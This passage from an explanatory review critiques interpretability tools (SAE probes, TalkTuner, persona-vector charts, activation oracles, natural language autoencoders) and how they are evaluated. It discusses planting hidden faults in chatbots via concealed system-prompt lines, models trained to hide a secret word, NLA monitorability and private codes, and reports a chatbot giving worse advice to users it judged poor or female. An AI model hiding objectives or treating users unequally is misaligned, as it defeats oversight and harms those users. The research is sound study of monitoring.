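Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Each SAE probe was a classifier trained only on the features whose average activity differed most between the two answers, while the ordinary probes used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. To imitate a developer's position, the researchers chose the best method for each task using one set of data and scored it on another, with and without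 SAE probes among the options.

Having SAE probes available made the results slightly worse. They were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks but didn't do well enough on new data to justify the choice. The researchers had expected SAE probes to do better when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, since a feature that already stands for a concept should need less data. They found no advantage in these conditions, or when test data differed from training data. Results with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, were similar.

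A feature's label can mislead even when it fits every example anyone has looked at. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. A user working in French would have seen an inactive feature and had no way of knowing that it responded only to English.

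Other labels were wrong. The best feature for recognizing places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An end user would have seen the label but not the AUC.

The comparison covers accuracy at reading a known property, and SAEs may be more useful for other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues present it as one carefully tested case, not a verdict on the method. It still matters for displays for end users, who usually need a few specific names to be right. A trained probe has a known error rate on labelled examples, while a feature picked from a dictionary has one only if someone tests it. Correlated concepts can mislead a probe too, and a "lung edge" probe trained on patients with drains will go wrong in the same way as the TCAV vector.

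### Where named features help

Features can be very useful to developers even when their names are only roughly right. This is because developers often don't know what they are looking for, and a probe can't detect a concept that nobody has labelled.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on bad grammar in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It conflicted with many of the dataset's labels, but the sentences it flagged often were ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label for 25%. In another dataset, meant for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, the most useful feature fired mainly on punctuation. The AI's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space, so a detector trained on this data could do well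 by checking whether a text ends in a full stop.

The researchers later showed that ordinary probes could also have uncovered both faults. But they found the faults first with the SAE, and tools for browsing and labelling its features already existed. They also point out that a dictionary can offer many separate features to inspect, rather than the single answer a probe gives.

Nicolson describes a related tool for concepts without example images. It builds a concept vector from a written phrase, using a model that relates text to images. He shows how engineers can use it to debug a chest X-ray classifier. A developer could type "chest drain" and see whether the pneumothorax score changes.

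Low sensitivity does little harm in this kind of work. A grammar feature that fires on only 30% of the ungrammatical sentences still gives the developer a list of suspect labels, and she checks each one herself. She acts only when the feature fires, so she needs precision. A radiologist who is reassured when a "chest drain" feature doesn't fire, however, depends on its sensitivity, because she has no time to check the other scans for drains it missed.

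SAEs also let developers measure how much they leave out. Anyone with access to the model can compute the difference between a and â for each input. In the toy case, the merged feature leaves a squared error of 0.04 out of a total of 26.64, or about 0.15%. An engineer who saw a large error on a particular scan would know that something in the activation had no name yet.

A small reconstruction error is weak evidence that the features are named correctly. In the experiments with GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 in the largest dictionary reduced the average error from 1.35 to 0.89, but the rarer features became less reliable over the same range of k. The error also depends only on the directions and their values, so swapping the labels "chest drain" and "displaced lung edge" would not change it.

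## Showing chatbot users readings of a model's internal state

Most tools that display named activations are for researchers and developers. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) list eleven such interfaces as examples and class only three as meant for lay users. All three accompany chatbots. One shows what the activations indicate about the user, and the other two, both from a team at MIT, show what they indicate about the chatbot's personality. Some of those who compiled the list also worked on these systems, and it may have missed others.

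All three use directions that researchers chose in advance. Users see a few familiar words, such as "age" or "empathetic", instead of thousands of machine-labelled features. With so few labels, it is practical to test each one. The teams did test them, though mostly on text that other language models had written.

### Guesses about the user

A chatbot may give users different advice depending on whether their messages suggest a wealthy adult or a teenager with little money. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that lets users see and change what the chatbot has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It works with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available model from Meta.

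The readings come from probes, which are trained on conversations labelled with facts about the user. No suitable collection existed, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user who was, for example, male or an adolescent. GPT-4 then inferred the attribute from the text. Its answers matched the assigned labels in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it usually couldn't identify a user's education unless the user stated it.

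To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and records the 5,120 activations at its last word. Call this list x. Each category has its own probe with weights θ, which computes

p = σ(θ · x)

Each probe has the same form as the last step of the X-ray classifier in the first section. On synthetic conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Text from real people is harder to classify, and the gender probe's balanced accuracy on Reddit comments by 3,044 users was 85%.

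Asking the chatbot directly works much less well. When Chen and colleagues asked it for the user's gender, it declined in 88% of the conversations. In one example, the correct answer could be read from the middle layers but not from the last two. This is a good argument for using activations, since they can contain information that is missing from the chatbot's answers.

However, the added sentence makes the dashboard harder to interpret. The probe reads the model's state when the model is about to name the user's gender. The model writes its actual reply without that sentence, and a property that a probe can read may not affect the reply.

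For the controls, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, where the model begins its reply. When a user sets gender to "male", the software shifts the activations along the matching probe's direction v:

new x = x + N × v

N sets the strength of the shift. In their tests, the researchers used N = 8 and applied the shift to ten of the model's layers until the reply was complete.

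They tested the controls with 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they produced two replies with opposite settings and asked GPT-4 to match the replies to the settings. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute (guessing would give 50%). When they shifted the activations along the *reading* probes' directions instead, it was correct for 80% to 93%.

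TalkTuner therefore reads one set of directions and changes another. When a user moves a control and gets a different reply, she learns that the control works, but not how much the directions behind the reading on her screen contributed to the original reply. The results for those directions suggest that they have some influence.

Some of the effects were hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

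### What 19 people made of the dashboard

Nineteen people tried the system. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. They asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot for one task, the dashboard for another and the dashboard with controls for the third.

After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they matched more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, and the dashboard then showed her as a man with some schooling. The study had so few participants that the gap between men and women could be due to chance.

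A reading can be wrong about the user but still accurately reflect the model's internal state. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed his gender as female. The incorrect reading explained the suggestions, and the researchers saw this kind of case several times. If the probe had displayed "male", it would have scored higher on accuracy but been less useful for explaining the model's advice.

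Ten participants said their trust depended on whether the dashboard described them correctly. This is a sensible way to judge whether the chatbot's advice will suit them. Users know their own age, so they can check the dashboard's guess in a way the radiologist can't, since she doesn't know what h₁ stands for. But this check doesn't show whether the guess affected the advice.

Nearly half the participants identified biased replies. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three got more detailed answers with gender set to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers with that setting, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile. Finding such biases often lowered participants' trust, as it should when a chatbot gives some people worse answers.

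Participants made these discoveries mainly by changing a setting in the controls and comparing the two replies, which was in effect a counterfactual experiment. They could have run a cruder version on any chatbot by typing "I'm a man" and asking again. Five of them volunteered that they preferred the controls to writing long prompts, and Chen and colleagues add that the controls keep personal details out of the chat history. But nobody in the study searched for bias by typing, so it is hard to know how much using the activations helped. A single pair of replies is also weak evidence if the chatbot picks its words partly at random.

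Participants rated their wish to see the readings in future at 6.11 out of 7, and they were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. But five people found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy, for example that companies would use the inferences to target advertising.

In this exploratory study, Chen and colleagues collected reactions and design ideas from a group small enough to spend time with. These included kinds of bias the researchers had not expected. The study did not measure whether people with the dashboard make better decisions.

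### Persona vectors

TalkTuner's users can check the readings against what they know about themselves. A display of the chatbot's own personality is harder to check, because it can take many conversations to find out whether a chatbot flatters people.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built such a display for people who design their own chatbots. A designer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot follows in every conversation. The instruction "be supportive" may produce a companion that never challenges a harmful idea, and the designer might not notice until much later. The display is meant to warn her before she starts chatting by predicting eight traits: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity and hallucination (stating false things).

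For each trait the researchers computed a persona vector, a direction in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another openly available Meta model. For empathy the steps were as follows:

1. Have a language model write five pairs of opposite system prompts, in which one asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. Run the chatbot on 40 questions under each of the ten prompts and record its activations during the 400 replies.
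3. Have a second language model rate the empathy of each reply from 0 to 100, and discard replies that landed on the wrong side of 50.
4. Average the activations over each reply, then over all the empathetic replies and all the detached ones.
5. Subtract the detached average from the empathetic average.

The result is the persona vector b. To score a new system prompt, the software takes the activations a at the prompt's last token (a token is a word or part of a word) and measures how far they extend in the direction of b:

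s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. In a made-up case with two activations, suppose the empathetic replies average (4, 3) and the detached ones (1, −1). Then b = (3, 4), which has length 5. A new system prompt with activations (2, 1) gets a score of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2.

To choose a layer, the researchers had a language model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five requested strengths, and checked how closely the scores at each layer followed the requested strength. On average, the scores at layer 20 followed it most closely.

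Raw scores for different traits have very different scales, so the last step is to rescale them. The researchers generated 50 extreme prompts per trait, then divided the trait's positive scores by the highest score from those prompts and its negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest empathy score was 4, the example prompt would appear on the chart as 50% empathetic. A negative score would appear under "unempathetic". The chart is a sunburst, a ring of coloured wedges that extend further out for stronger traits.

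Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent meaning. A designer who shortens a prompt without changing its meaning might therefore see the wedges grow and wrongly conclude that she has changed the chatbot's character.

Some wedges are also much more dependable than others. The share of the variation in a score that the requested strength accounts for (R²) was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, about 0.56 for encouragement and sycophancy, and only 0.34 for hallucination. These figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the same prompts that the researchers used to choose the layer.

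The team suggests that hallucination is harder to elicit consistently than a trait like formality, and that refusals left fewer usable replies for the safety-related traits. They consider the scores accurate enough for their study. But the chart showed the hallucination wedge like the others, with a percentage and no warning, even though about two-thirds of the variation in its score came from something other than the requested level. That wedge may be one of the most important for someone building a chatbot for people in distress.

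Even the high R² values show only that a score follows the behavior requested in a prompt, not that the chatbot then behaves that way.

### More trust, the same chatbots

To test the chart, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to create a chatbot that could give emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt, predicted the chatbot's traits and answered questions about trust. Then 42 saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone chatted for ten minutes and could revise the prompt at any time.

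| Measure | Without chart | With chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after chatting (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | 0.042 |
| Got the character they wanted (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | 0.315 |
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | 0.452 |

Participants who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to have it again at 6.05. But they revised their prompts no more than participants who did not see it, their finished chatbots had similar trait scores, and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

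The difference in trust corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.46. The paper's abstract presents it as an effect of the interface, but the evidence for that is thin. The questionnaire measured seven outcomes, and only trust after chatting differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.042). The paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons, and the result would not be significant after a standard one. If the chart had no effect and the seven outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be about 30%. The outcomes overlap, so the true chance is probably lower.

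The result is weaker still because the people who were about to see the chart already reported somewhat more trust than the others. That difference wasn't significant, but part of the final gap existed before anyone saw a chart. It is fairer to compare how much trust changed in each group, and that difference was far from significant (p = 0.437).

Even a solid increase in trust ratings would be hard to interpret, because every participant built a different chatbot and nobody measured which ones deserved trust. Ratings can also change without users changing their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that a display linking a chatbot's claims to evidence lowered users' trust but not their reliance.

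Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the chart changed little even though people liked it. One explanation they give is that the task was too easy, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot. The "toxic" score supports this explanation. It was zero for all 80 participants, so the chart showed no toxicity for them to correct. They also point out that one short session gave people little time to learn how prompts affect the wedges, and that people may need a nudge to think carefully about what they see.

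These replies are reasonable. The averages in the table imply that at least a third of the people in each group never revised their prompt, so a chart could not have improved their revisions. The study is therefore weak evidence either that such charts are useless or that they build trust.

Their other reply is that transparency is valuable in itself. People who can see how their prompt affects the model's internal state can give informed consent to using the model, even if they can't control or fully predict it. This argument has some merit, since a person may reasonably want to know what her companion app is set up to do, whether or not she then changes it. But her consent is informed only if the information is right, and she may misunderstand what she is consenting to if she takes a short hallucination wedge as a sign that the chatbot is truthful.

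### Scores as the answer key

The study's other main finding is that people misjudge the chatbots they design. Participants' predictions differed significantly from the persona scores for 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse (counting each end of a scale as a trait). They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious and less sycophantic. The team calls this an optimism bias and considers it the main reason to give users a display.

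However, the researchers compared the predictions only with the model's scores. Nobody read the conversations to judge how empathetic the chatbots had been, so when a participant predicts 80% empathy and the score is 50%, the participant may be too optimistic or the score may be too low.

A score depends heavily on how the researchers rescaled it. In the made-up example, a raw score of 2 became 50% because the most extreme test prompt scored 4. If that prompt had scored 2.5, the same chatbot would have appeared 80% empathetic and the participant's prediction would have been exactly right.

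The zero point is arbitrary too. In the example, the average empathetic reply has a raw score of 4.8 and the average detached reply has −0.2. The new prompt's score of 2 is slightly closer to the detached replies, but the chart would still label it "empathetic" because it is above zero. A good R² doesn't rule out either problem, because stretching the scale or moving its zero doesn't change R².

People did much better at ranking. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, and for empathy the correlation was 0.68. So participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, and most of the "miscalibration" concerns exact levels, which is where the scores are least trustworthy. (Karny and colleagues themselves suspect that converting coarse ratings into decimals made people's predictions look more extreme.)

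### A display that updates during the conversation

The same team has since run a larger and better study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The new display updates after every message and plots how each trait has changed. The study uses a bigger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits, which no longer include hallucination. The scores closely follow the requested strengths, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. Three people who rated a sample of the test prompts mostly agreed with the intended strengths.

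The 246 participants each talked to two chatbots. Nobody saw a display in the first session. In the second, some again saw no display, some saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and some saw the updating version. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot's traits. The researchers measured error as the typical distance between these ratings and the chatbot's average scores over the conversation.

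Participants who saw either display made smaller errors than those who saw no display (d = −0.36), and errors were smaller with the updating display than with the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). This time trust rose only among participants who saw no display, and their confidence in predicting the chatbot rose too. The team interprets this as a sign that the displays reduce overconfidence. The result does not support the earlier finding that a chart raises trust.

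The correct answers in this study were again the model's own scores, and people with the updating display had been watching those scores for ten minutes, so they may have been copying the answers. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and so couldn't read off one value. But remembering roughly where a wedge has been and reporting the average is not much harder than reading it once, and it doesn't require understanding the chatbot.

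More worryingly, participants' ratings in the first session moved further from the scores after ten minutes with the chatbot. Before chatting, they had read only the system prompt. The typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for a standard assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing one (the ratings and scores run from −1 to 1). The team concludes that seeing a chatbot's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. Another possibility is that the scores describe the replies poorly, so people who read the replies carefully move away from the scores.

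Two participants illustrate the difficulty. One saw the fixed chart, which indicated slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The hidden scores had turned sharply negative partway through, so they matched this participant's judgment. The other had the updating display but ignored it, saying they could judge the replies without it. They asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot very kind and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The score had been negative on every turn, so the study counted the rating as a large error.

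The researchers say that these replies read as supportive on the surface. They might defend the score by arguing that activations can reveal a disposition that doesn't show in the text, such as a tendency to flatter in a chatbot that hasn't obviously flattered anyone. That could be true, and it would make such displays very valuable. To support it, they would need to show that a negative empathy score predicts something people can later observe, such as a cold reply when the user is in trouble. Otherwise, a participant who trusts the display over a kind reply may just be believing a wrong score.

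### Planting a fault

A better test would give the chatbot a fault that the researchers know about and measure whether the display helps people find it. The correct answer would then come from the chatbot's behaviour instead of its activations. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a display that wasn't based on activations, in which researchers planted falsehoods in plausible texts to see whether showing people checked claims helped them judge how accurate the texts were.

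A support chatbot's fault might be that it endorses a user's plan to stop taking medication whenever the user sounds certain. Researchers would build one chatbot with this fault and one without. People who don't know which is which would read transcripts from both and confirm that only the first misbehaves. The fault must not be obvious from the system prompt that participants see, and it should be rare enough that most people won't run into it in ten minutes. The researchers could install the fault with a hidden line in the system prompt or by training the model further. A hidden line would be the easier case for persona vectors, because researchers derive them from contrasting system prompts.

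Participants would each get one chatbot and decide whether to release it to people in distress, with a bonus for the right decision. They would also have to name any fault they found. The study would need four groups:

- One group sees only a list of traits to watch for.
- Another sees the real chart.
- A third sees a chart that belongs to a different chatbot, without knowing it. If this group does as well as the one with the real chart, then the information in the chart isn't what helped.
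- The last sees the chatbot's replies to a dozen standard test questions. This needs no access to activations, so a chart that can't beat it is hard to justify.

The researchers should count rejections of the faulty chatbot separately from rejections of the sound one, just as studies of reliance should separate wrong answers from right ones. If the real chart raises rejections of the faulty chatbot from 40% to 60% but also raises rejections of the sound one from 10% to 30%, it has mostly made people more suspicious of both. The study would need about 97 people judging the faulty chatbot in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%. That is more than twice as many as in either group of the 2025 study.

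The same design could test TalkTuner with a chatbot that plans shorter trips for users who seem poor. Some participants would have the dashboard, and others would look for unequal treatment by typing different descriptions of themselves.

Planting a fault that the chart measures badly would also be useful. A support chatbot that invents helpline numbers is hallucinating, but with an R² of 0.34, the hallucination wedge might stay short. Participants reassured by the short wedge could then catch fewer faulty chatbots than participants without a chart.

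## Putting activations into words

The displays in the previous section show only traits that someone chose beforehand. A researcher would have to think of a trait like "gives way to confident people" and find a direction for it before a chart could reveal the problem with the support chatbot that endorses a confident user's plan to stop her medication. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, so in principle it can reveal things that nobody thought to look for.

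Verbalizers come in two main kinds. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations of another model, the target model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, and is trained on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced NLAs at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

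### Asking questions about an activation

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied four oracles for openly available models. Each oracle is a copy of its target model with a small set of extra weights, and it works in four steps:

1. The target model processes a prompt, and the software records its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens.
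2. The oracle receives a prompt of its own, with ten placeholder tokens followed by a question.
3. At each placeholder, the software adds the target's activation to the oracle's.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

If h is the target's activation and r is the oracle's, the third step is

new r = r + s × ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

where s is a strength setting, normally 1. For example, if r = (5, 0) and h = (6, 8), the direction of h is (0.6, 0.8) and the new r is (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). An h of (3, 4) would give the same result, so the oracle can't tell a strong activation from a faint one in the same direction.

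Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. All four oracles follow a training method by Karvonen and colleagues, who used about a million examples, each pairing activations with the correct output. The tasks include answering questions about a system prompt, yes/no classification and predicting the words around the activation. In each case, the answer comes from the text that produced the activation. Nobody has a known answer to "Why did the chatbot agree with her?", so anyone who asks an oracle that question has to assume that what it learned from easier questions carries over.

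Torrielli and colleagues tested whether the oracles could name a secret word from a target model's activations alone. Researchers had trained the target models to give hints about the word, one of 20, without ever writing it. Without the activations, an oracle could be right at most 5% of the time.

| Target model | Right when writing freely | Right when choosing from the 20 words | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of agreement |
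|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The oracles clearly extracted some information from the activations, but most of their free-form answers were wrong. The wrong answers were mostly words like "secret" or "password", often taken from the question.

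The last two columns show how well two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than chance). For stated confidence, the researchers asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right on 22% of the questions. For agreement, they asked the same question 20 times with some randomness and counted how often the most common answer appeared. In one pair of examples, an oracle gave 100% as its stated confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

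Agreement was also much better calibrated than stated confidence. On average, it differed from the actual chance of being right by 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle, while stated confidence was off by 56 to 78 points. A product that displays an oracle's own "I'm 95% sure" would therefore give users a number with almost no information.

Agreement measures whether an answer is repeatable, so an oracle with a fixed wrong assumption could give the same wrong answer 20 times. Matches are also harder to count when answers are longer than one word, because two sentences about a chatbot's motives seldom match exactly. Giving the oracle a list of candidates raised accuracy on every model, but Torrielli and colleagues point out that someone looking for a hidden objective doesn't have such a list.

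Other weaknesses are harder for a user to notice. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 41% of the time when it read a layer three-quarters of the way through the target model, but 6% when it read the middle layer. Jakkli and colleagues, whose work Torrielli and colleagues discuss, found that about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. They also warn that an oracle can answer by reconstructing the text near the activation, in which case the answer contains nothing that isn't already in the conversation.

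The wording of a question also affects the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by as much as ten points. One oracle was asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that a question can give the oracle material for a false answer. A user who asks "Is the chatbot flattering me?" has already suggested flattery as a plausible answer.

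### A round trip through English

An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question about it. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

The software records an activation h from one layer of the target model, typically about two-thirds of the way through, and scales it to length 1. It then inserts h into the verbalizer's prompt in the place where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages describing it. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the description without seeing h and produces its own version, ĥ. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

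loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

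The researchers begin with a warm start, because an unmodified copy of the target model has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4.

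The summaries are guesses, because Claude Opus 4.5 is given the text but not the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt steers its answers. The verbalizer thus learns to describe a model's internal state by imitating another model's guesses about what such a state might contain.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning. The reconstructor can learn from its errors by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer can't, because gradients don't pass through the choice of a word. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those with smaller reconstruction errors. If three descriptions have errors of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30, the average is 0.20, so the first two become more likely and the third less likely. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

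The loss doesn't require the text to be readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Swapping the labels of two features in a sparse autoencoder doesn't change its reconstruction error, and the same is true of an NLA's descriptions. If an NLA described three activations correctly, and the verbalizer and the reconstructor then both swapped the descriptions in the same way, the reconstruction error would stay the same even though the descriptions would no longer all be correct.

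| Conversation behind the activation | Original description | Description after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A woman plans to stop her medication | "Announces a medical decision" | "Requests a pasta recipe" |
| A man wants to cook pasta | "Requests a pasta recipe" | "Complains about a landlord" |
| A tenant has no heating | "Complains about a landlord" | "Announces a medical decision" |

The reconstructor now turns "Requests a pasta recipe" into the activation from the medication conversation, which is exactly what the loss demands. All three activations come back as accurately as before, and all three descriptions are wrong. In general, let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and P any one-to-one exchange of descriptions. Replace V(h) with P(V(h)), and R(z) with R(P⁻¹(z)), where z is a description and P⁻¹ undoes the exchange. Then

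R(P⁻¹(P(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so ĥ and the loss stay the same. An FVE of 0.7, or even 1, is compatible with every description being false.

A wholesale exchange like this is unlikely in practice. Both parts can already use ordinary English when training begins, the warm start ties descriptions to the right topics, and the penalty discourages drift from that starting point. But these safeguards only preserve what the verbalizer learned at the start. If the summaries contained a systematic mistake about what models think, the reconstruction loss would not tend to correct it.

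An experiment by Zhang and Turner comes close to testing this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that they gave one NLA a normal warm start and another a warm start on implausible claims. The two ended up with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal NLA's share from 21%. These plausibility figures depend on the judge, whose reliability is uncertain, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

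Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical argument to the same effect. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. In their example, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the explanation with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as far as the new wording changed ĥ, whichever account was true.

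The argument shows that a high FVE is no evidence of whether the explanatory parts are true or false. It doesn't show that they are usually false, because a verbalizer could get them right for other reasons, such as having started as a copy of the model it describes.

Denamganaï tested how much the score responds to false claims, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test favored the NLA because the reader was its own reconstructor, which could compare each description with the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the correct description with descriptions of eight other conversations, and the correct one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then made copies of the correct description with a single claim changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law. The original scored higher than these copies only 60.2% of the time, where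 chance is 50%.

Substituting a description of another conversation increased the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between activations, by about 24 degrees, while one false claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A true description in new words therefore increased the error more than a false one in nearly the original words.

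This result comes from one NLA and only 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, is consistent with either no ability to detect a false claim or a modest one. Denamganaï tested only claims that anyone could check against the conversation, not claims about what the model plans or intends, which a user would most want to know about.

### Evidence that the words carry meaning

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, with information hidden in odd word choices, rewriting a description would destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Denamganaï similarly found that a typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description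 of a different conversation did. But about one paraphrase in 20 moved it over 25% as far, and nothing in the text distinguished these paraphrases from the rest.

These tests make a private code unlikely, but they don't rule out swapped descriptions. A reconstructor that links "Requests a pasta recipe" to the medication conversation could still do so after the phrase is translated into French.

Tests on known facts are better evidence against such an exchange. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five kinds of task in which they could tell what an activation ought to contain, and checked whether a reader could recover it from the description. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models. But on the classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, so it had nearly all of its accuracy before most of the training. A language model that read the original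 text would probably do well on all five tasks, so good scores don't show that the activation revealed anything beyond that text.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a harder version with pairs of nearly identical texts. If one text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other is "Bob lent Alice a book", a description that mentions only lending and a book doesn't show who lent it. The researchers measured how many times more probable a language model found the right answer when it read the right description instead of the other text's. This ratio was typically about 2 to 3 after the warm start and about 3 to 11 after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Training for reconstruction therefore adds specific, usable information, even though it doesn't check each claim.

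The most direct evidence comes from editing a description and seeing whether the target model behaves differently. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the *first* line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

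Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

Then they added this direction to the model's real activation at the end of the first line:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time. Some of the other completions were strange, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

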